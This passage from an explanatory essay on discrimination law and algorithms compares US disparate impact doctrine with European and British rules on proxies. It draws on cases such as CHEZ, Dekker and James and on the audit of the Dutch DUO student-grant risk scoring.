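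The main constitutional argument against impact liability is that it encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent. HUD argues that organisations must examine outcomes by race to know whether they risk liability, and then face pressure to change those outcomes by treating racial groups differently. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* quotes a similar argument from the Justice Department's opinion on employment. The mortgage bankers say that race-conscious choices are the surest way to avoid liability in New Jersey, although federal law prohibits lenders from considering race in credit decisions.

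Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, replies that the law forbids only *unjustified* impact and protects people of every race. An employer can keep a test that measures what the job requires unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. Some commenters on the credit rule objected that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders using race to avoid liability. Others noted that borrowers, unlike college applicants, do not compete for a fixed number of places.

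Whether a lender can legally remove a path-specific effect depends on how it does so. A bank that stops using zip codes applies the same rule to everyone, and needs data on race only to check the results. But under Zhang and colleagues' method, applicants with the same zip code and income can have different chances of approval depending on their race, and Chiappa and Gillam's method adjusts an applicant's neighbourhood score according to her race. A lender that used either method to decide real applications would be considering race, and would probably commit disparate treatment.

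Disparate impact law does not usually require such corrections. A lender with a justified practice should win under the usual three-step test if no race-neutral alternative would serve its purpose as well. The more serious concern is that lenders cannot be sure in advance what a court will accept as justified. A cautious lender might adjust its approval rates by race to avoid a lawsuit, even one it would have won. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the CFPB's case is weaker because it gives no examples.

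### What a measured redlining effect can still prove

In late 2026, the legal use of a measured effect through zip code depends on the type of decision:

| Law | Decisions covered | Use of a measured redlining effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages, home sales and rentals | Can support an impact claim in court |
| Title VII | Employment | Can support an impact claim by workers |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All types of credit | Evidence of intent; supports an impact claim only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
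| Title VI | Federally funded programmes | Evidence of intent in private lawsuits |
| State laws | Varies by state | Can support an impact claim where state law allows one |

Even where a disparate impact claim is possible, the effect along a path is only part of the evidence. The plaintiff has to link that effect to a practice, which the defendant can then try to justify. If several practices use zip codes, a single estimate for the whole path will not show which of them caused the harm.

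A measured effect can also help prove disparate treatment. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court treated impact as a starting point for investigating intent, alongside evidence such as the history of a decision and departures from normal procedure. The Justice Department's recent opinion allows this use, describing disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Manatt's *DOJ*).

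Suppose an audit finds that a lender's zip-code flags lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 15 percentage points. If the flagged zip codes have unusually high default rates, the lender has an obvious explanation other than race. If their default rates are no higher than elsewhere, and the lender chose the zip codes by hand, discriminatory intent becomes much more plausible. The path-specific effect could be 15 points in both cases, so evidence about how the lender chose the zip codes would matter more than a more precise estimate of the effect.

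Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but federal rules generally prevent other lenders from asking about it, so auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses. An estimate based partly on address builds a connection between race and zip code into the data used to measure redlining. An auditor could therefore exaggerate the effect of race through zip code, or mistake an effect of address among people of the same race for a racial disparity.

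Student loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so a borrower challenging a variable like Earnest's under federal credit law would now have to prove intent or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. A mortgage applicant could bring a disparate-impact claim against the same variable under the Fair Housing Act.

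## How European and British law treat proxies

In Europe, a lender can defend a zip-code rule as proportionate if the rule counts as indirect discrimination, but has almost no defence if it counts as direct discrimination. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines both kinds. Under the directive, a neutral rule that puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by "appropriate and necessary" means. A leading judgment on the directive's definitions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015).

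Accurate prediction does not excuse direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2011 ruling that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. Statutes allow a few exceptions, such as genuine job requirements. Another exception arose in *Coll, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State for Justice*, a 2017 case about hostels for released prisoners. England and Wales had 94 hostels for men and six for women, none of them in London, so women were more likely to end up far from their families. The UK Supreme Court ruled that this was direct sex discrimination. British equality law allowed the government to justify it, but the government had not yet done so.

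Under European and British law, neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent. Using a proxy can therefore be direct discrimination in Europe even when it would not be disparate treatment in the United States.

### Pregnancy and pension age

Elisabeth Dekker applied to be an instructor at a training centre and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. According to *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, a summary in an Estonian human rights guide, the committee recommended her as the best candidate. The board turned her down because nobody would reimburse the centre for the benefits it would have to pay her. In 1990 the Court of Justice ruled that the cost to the centre was no defence and that rejecting her was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

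In the British case of *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, from the same year, the council gave free entry to its swimming pool to people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay, but his wife did not. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that a benign motive was irrelevant and that the man would have got in free but for his sex. According to *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive*, the judges regarded "pensionable age" as shorthand for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man.

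Weerts and colleagues call criteria like these "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. British judges also say "indissociable".

The causal definitions classify the same cases differently. In Dekker's case the path is

sex → pregnancy → refusal

Pregnancy is a mediator. If the employer treats men and non-pregnant women alike, sex has no direct effect, so under the definition of Zhang and colleagues the employer discriminates indirectly at most. Suppose 4 percent of the women who apply for a job are pregnant, and the employer interviews every applicant except them. The effect through pregnancy is 4 percentage points, below the 5-point threshold, so the employer passes the test even if the analyst lists pregnancy as a redlining attribute. In law, however, the employer has discriminated directly against every pregnant applicant.

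An analyst could reproduce the legal answer by treating pregnancy as part of sex, using one variable with the values "man", "pregnant woman" and "other woman". The courts have in effect treated pregnancy this way, but not most other characteristics associated with sex. Some critics of causal models propose something similar for race and its components.

### Electricity meters in a Roma district

The closest European counterpart to redlining involved an electricity company, CHEZ. In 1999 and 2000, it put the meters of Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, on pylons six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it installed them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's property. CHEZ said people in Gizdova mahala had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop there, believed the company was overcharging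 her but could not read her meter to check.

Bulgarian institutions disagreed on how to classify the practice. The anti-discrimination commission first called it indirect discrimination. After a court annulled that decision, the commission called it direct discrimination based on the location of Nikolova's shop. In similar cases, the Supreme Administrative Court had found no discrimination of either kind. A court in Sofia then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

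The Court of Justice answered that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's inhabitants. It left that question of fact to the Sofia court, but listed evidence that could support such a finding:

- CHEZ used the high pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- In other cases, it had reportedly said that Roma people did most of the tampering.
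- It had offered no proof of the tampering, which it called "common knowledge".
- For nearly 25 years, it had treated everyone in the district as a potential offender.

If the evidence raised a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that ethnicity had played no part in its decision.

If the practice was not direct discrimination, it would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim and that high meters probably helped. But the Sofia court also had to decide whether a less restrictive method would work, since other distributors had reportedly moved their meters back to a normal height. Even if no other method worked, it had to weigh the company's aims against the stigma and loss of access to the meters for residents, most of whom had apparently done nothing wrong. The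 Court of Justice thought the practice looked impossible to justify, but left the final assessment to the Sofia court. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity* reports that the Sofia court never ruled because the company agreed to lower the meters first.

Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court of Justice held that the directive protected her because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours on account of *their* ethnic origin. A causal definition that imagines a change in her own ethnicity would find no discrimination against her, since her meter would have been just as high. The court's question fits a graph of districts, in which a district's ethnic composition affects where the company puts the meters. By the same reasoning, if a European bank flagged an area because Black people lived there, a white applicant from that area could complain of direct discrimination.

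### A test for algorithms

In *CHEZ*, living in the district was not inextricably linked to being Roma, because other people lived there too. The company's reason was what could make the treatment direct. Weerts and colleagues think this approach is hard to apply to a trained model, because courts developed it by asking what went on in a decision-maker's mind. They concentrate instead on inextricably linked criteria, and set out two conditions for direct discrimination:

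- *Capacity*: an input, or a set of inputs, is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.
- *Use*: the model applies it in a way that leads to less favourable treatment.

The input need not be the main cause of the result, but it must significantly influence it. An auditor with access to the model can test this by changing the input for one applicant and comparing the scores. It is not enough for the input to be part of the background. Suppose a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She could only have been in that room because she was a woman, but the gym dismissed her for the theft.

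Weerts and colleagues looked for such inputs in the Adult data, which includes a variable for each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are male, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three are female. A lender that never recorded sex but gave wives lower scores than husbands would almost certainly be committing direct discrimination in law. In a causal graph, the effect of sex on the score would run entirely through the relationship variable, so the direct effect of sex would be zero.

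As with the women's college, an average measure of association could miss this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variable scores only 0.27 as a predictor of sex.

### How close the link must be

British courts require an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the characteristic. The UK Supreme Court's *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018) explains that judges need this test only when the stated criterion is something other than the characteristic itself. According to Weerts and colleagues, everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The barrister Dee Masters reads the cases as demanding a complete overlap in *Identifying direct discrimination in “proxy cases”* (2017). Neither version fits all the decisions:

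| Case | Criterion | Characteristic | Everyone disadvantaged has it? | Everyone who has it is disadvantaged? | Direct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* | Pregnancy | Being a woman | Yes | No | Yes |
| *James*, ages 60 to 64 | Pension age | Being a man | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Preddy v Bull* | Not being married | Being gay | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Onu v Taiwo* | Vulnerable visa status | Not being British | Yes | No | No |
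| *Patmalniece* | Failing a habitual residence test | Not being British | No | No | No |

*Patmalniece*, a case about pension credit, fits both versions because, as Masters explains, British people could also fail the residence test after a long absence. The hotel in *Preddy* let double rooms only to married couples, at a time when same-sex couples could not marry. It also turned away unmarried heterosexual couples, so not everyone it refused was gay. The correspondence becomes exact if we compare married couples with civil partners, as the Supreme Court later did in *Ashers*.

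*Onu* is harder to reconcile with *Dekker*. Employers mistreated two domestic workers whose visas made them dependent on those employers. Only foreigners need such a visa, just as only women become pregnant. Yet the Supreme Court found no direct race discrimination, because many other foreigners did not share the workers' vulnerability. The rulings may differ partly because they come from different courts.

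The Court of Justice does not always require an exact overlap between a proxy and a protected characteristic. In a 2021 case about religious dress, it held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, since anyone can have a belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require head coverings, even though the ban would also apply to a large political badge.

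A perfect statistical overlap is not enough either. All 23 people born in Laos in the Adult data are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the Court of Justice has ruled that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

Weerts and colleagues suggest that the courts look for a deterministic link, meaning that the criterion would not have applied but for the characteristic. Dekker, for example, could not have been pregnant but for her sex. This test explains the religious dress case better than statistics do, but it does not explain *Onu*, since a British worker would not have needed the visa. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent and that no court has stated this test.

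A zip code would probably fail any of these tests. With equal numbers of Black and white applicants in the loan model, 78 percent of those in flagged zip codes are Black. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar pension case. More than 80 percent of Spain's part-time workers were women, and the Court of Justice treated a rule that disadvantaged part-time workers as *indirect* sex discrimination. The but-for test also gives no certain answer for zip codes, because a Black applicant in a flagged zip code might have lived in one even if she had been white.

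### When only a combination is close enough

The link may also come from a combination of inputs. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once admitted only boys and now also admits girls. Neither attendance at the school nor age alone reveals much about an applicant's sex. But all former pupils above a certain age are men, so a rule that favours those people favours only men. Weerts and colleagues expect courts to accept at least some combinations of this kind as inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, but nobody knows how complicated a combination courts would accept.

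An auditor can search for such proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the first model's inputs. The second model should be of the same type as the first, so it can find the same kinds of patterns. Searching through many combinations of inputs will produce false alarms. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women, and a combination unrelated to sex picks out five people at random. The chance that all five have the same sex is 1 in 16, so among 1,000 such combinations about 60 would look like perfect proxies. Asking the but-for question helps rule these out, because an accidental combination has no plausible causal link to sex.

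Proving that a combination was used is harder when it consists of thousands of pixels in a photograph. The auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour, and would have to decide what counts as changing only skin colour.

### Keeping direct discrimination narrow

The main argument for defining direct discrimination narrowly is that the law allows almost no justification for it. Masters gives the example of an employer that requires its sales staff to work full time. This disadvantages women, who more often care for young children, but the employer would also refuse a man's request for part-time work. If the rule counted as direct discrimination, the employer could not defend it even if the job needed someone full time. Treating income as a proxy for race would similarly prevent a bank from considering whether applicants could repay.

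In *Ashers*, a Belfast bakery refused to make a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage", and lower courts found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people of every orientation support gay marriage and the bakery would have refused the slogan to anyone. New Law Journal's *Justices back bakers* (2018) reports that Lady Hale warned against extending equal treatment "beyond its proper scope". *Marking the Internal and External Limits of Discrimination Law* also defends such limits, partly for the sake of a liberal and plural society.

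On the other hand, a narrow category gives companies more opportunities to excuse harm. Weerts and colleagues mention a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, and which says it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe. A requirement of exact correspondence may also be easy to evade. If Eastleigh had charged a handful of women in their early sixties, the overlap would no longer have been exact, but men of that age would hardly have been better off.

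The argument for defining direct discrimination narrowly is strongest when courts examine justifications strictly, as the Court of Justice told the Sofia court to do. A claimant then loses less if the discrimination counts as indirect. But she still has to choose the right claim, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Coll* that the same conduct cannot be both direct and indirect discrimination.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

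Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some claim it while secretly living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used an algorithm to decide whom to check. It gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher. Staff went through the list in order of score and chose whom to investigate. Over that period, officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

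The agency did not consider anyone's ethnic background. To find out whether the checks had nevertheless affected some groups more than others, the non-profit Algorithm Audit obtained group-level figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which the government sent to parliament, compares students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin. For 2014, it gives these ratios:

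| Stage | Non-European background compared with Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Labelled high risk by the algorithm | 2.0 times as often |
| Selected by staff for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| Visited although no misuse was found | 3.0 times as often |

The first disparity came mainly from the vocational and distance criteria, which both correlate strongly with a non-European background. Most of the second arose after the algorithm had labelled students by risk, when staff chose which of them to select. If staff had selected the same share of each group within the high-risk and low-risk categories, the disparity could not have exceeded 2.0. In fact, among students labelled high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected.

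This does not prove that the staff discriminated directly. Their instructions excluded student houses and drew attention to students registered with relatives or close to their parents, so the same proxies may have affected selection twice. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but its remit did not cover how the bias arose at this stage. It also did not estimate path-specific effects, so its figures do not show how much of the disparity came through each criterion.

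The ratios in the table also suggest that visits to students with a non-European background found misuse more often. This does not establish that these students cheated more, because staff did not choose students at random, the random sample was too small to show whether they did, and Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased.

NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. The label "indirect" fits the doctrine because many students of Dutch origin also take vocational courses or live near their parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* also describes the checks as discrimination based on students' economic and social situation.

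The agency could still have tried to justify its criteria. Distance could be relevant, because a student who secretly lives at home might register at a nearby relative's address. But the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for any of the three criteria and concluded that the system was unlawful, according to Computable. The agency had also failed to evaluate how well the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), so, like CHEZ, it had relied on a suspicion it had not properly tested.

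The government set aside €61 million to compensate students. In 2026 it accepted liability for the harm caused by unjustified home visits and announced a further scheme, which Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* describes.

European privacy law makes such discrimination harder to detect, because it restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains an exception for data that are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues think its relationship with privacy law is still uncertain. They tested a method that needs no ethnic data, which sorts students into clusters and looks for one that the algorithm labels high risk unusually often. The cluster it found contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which matches the groups the audit had found to be disadvantaged. However,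 the algorithm gave higher scores for these same characteristics, so the method largely recovered the scoring rule. Linking the cluster to students' origins still required the figures from the statistics office.
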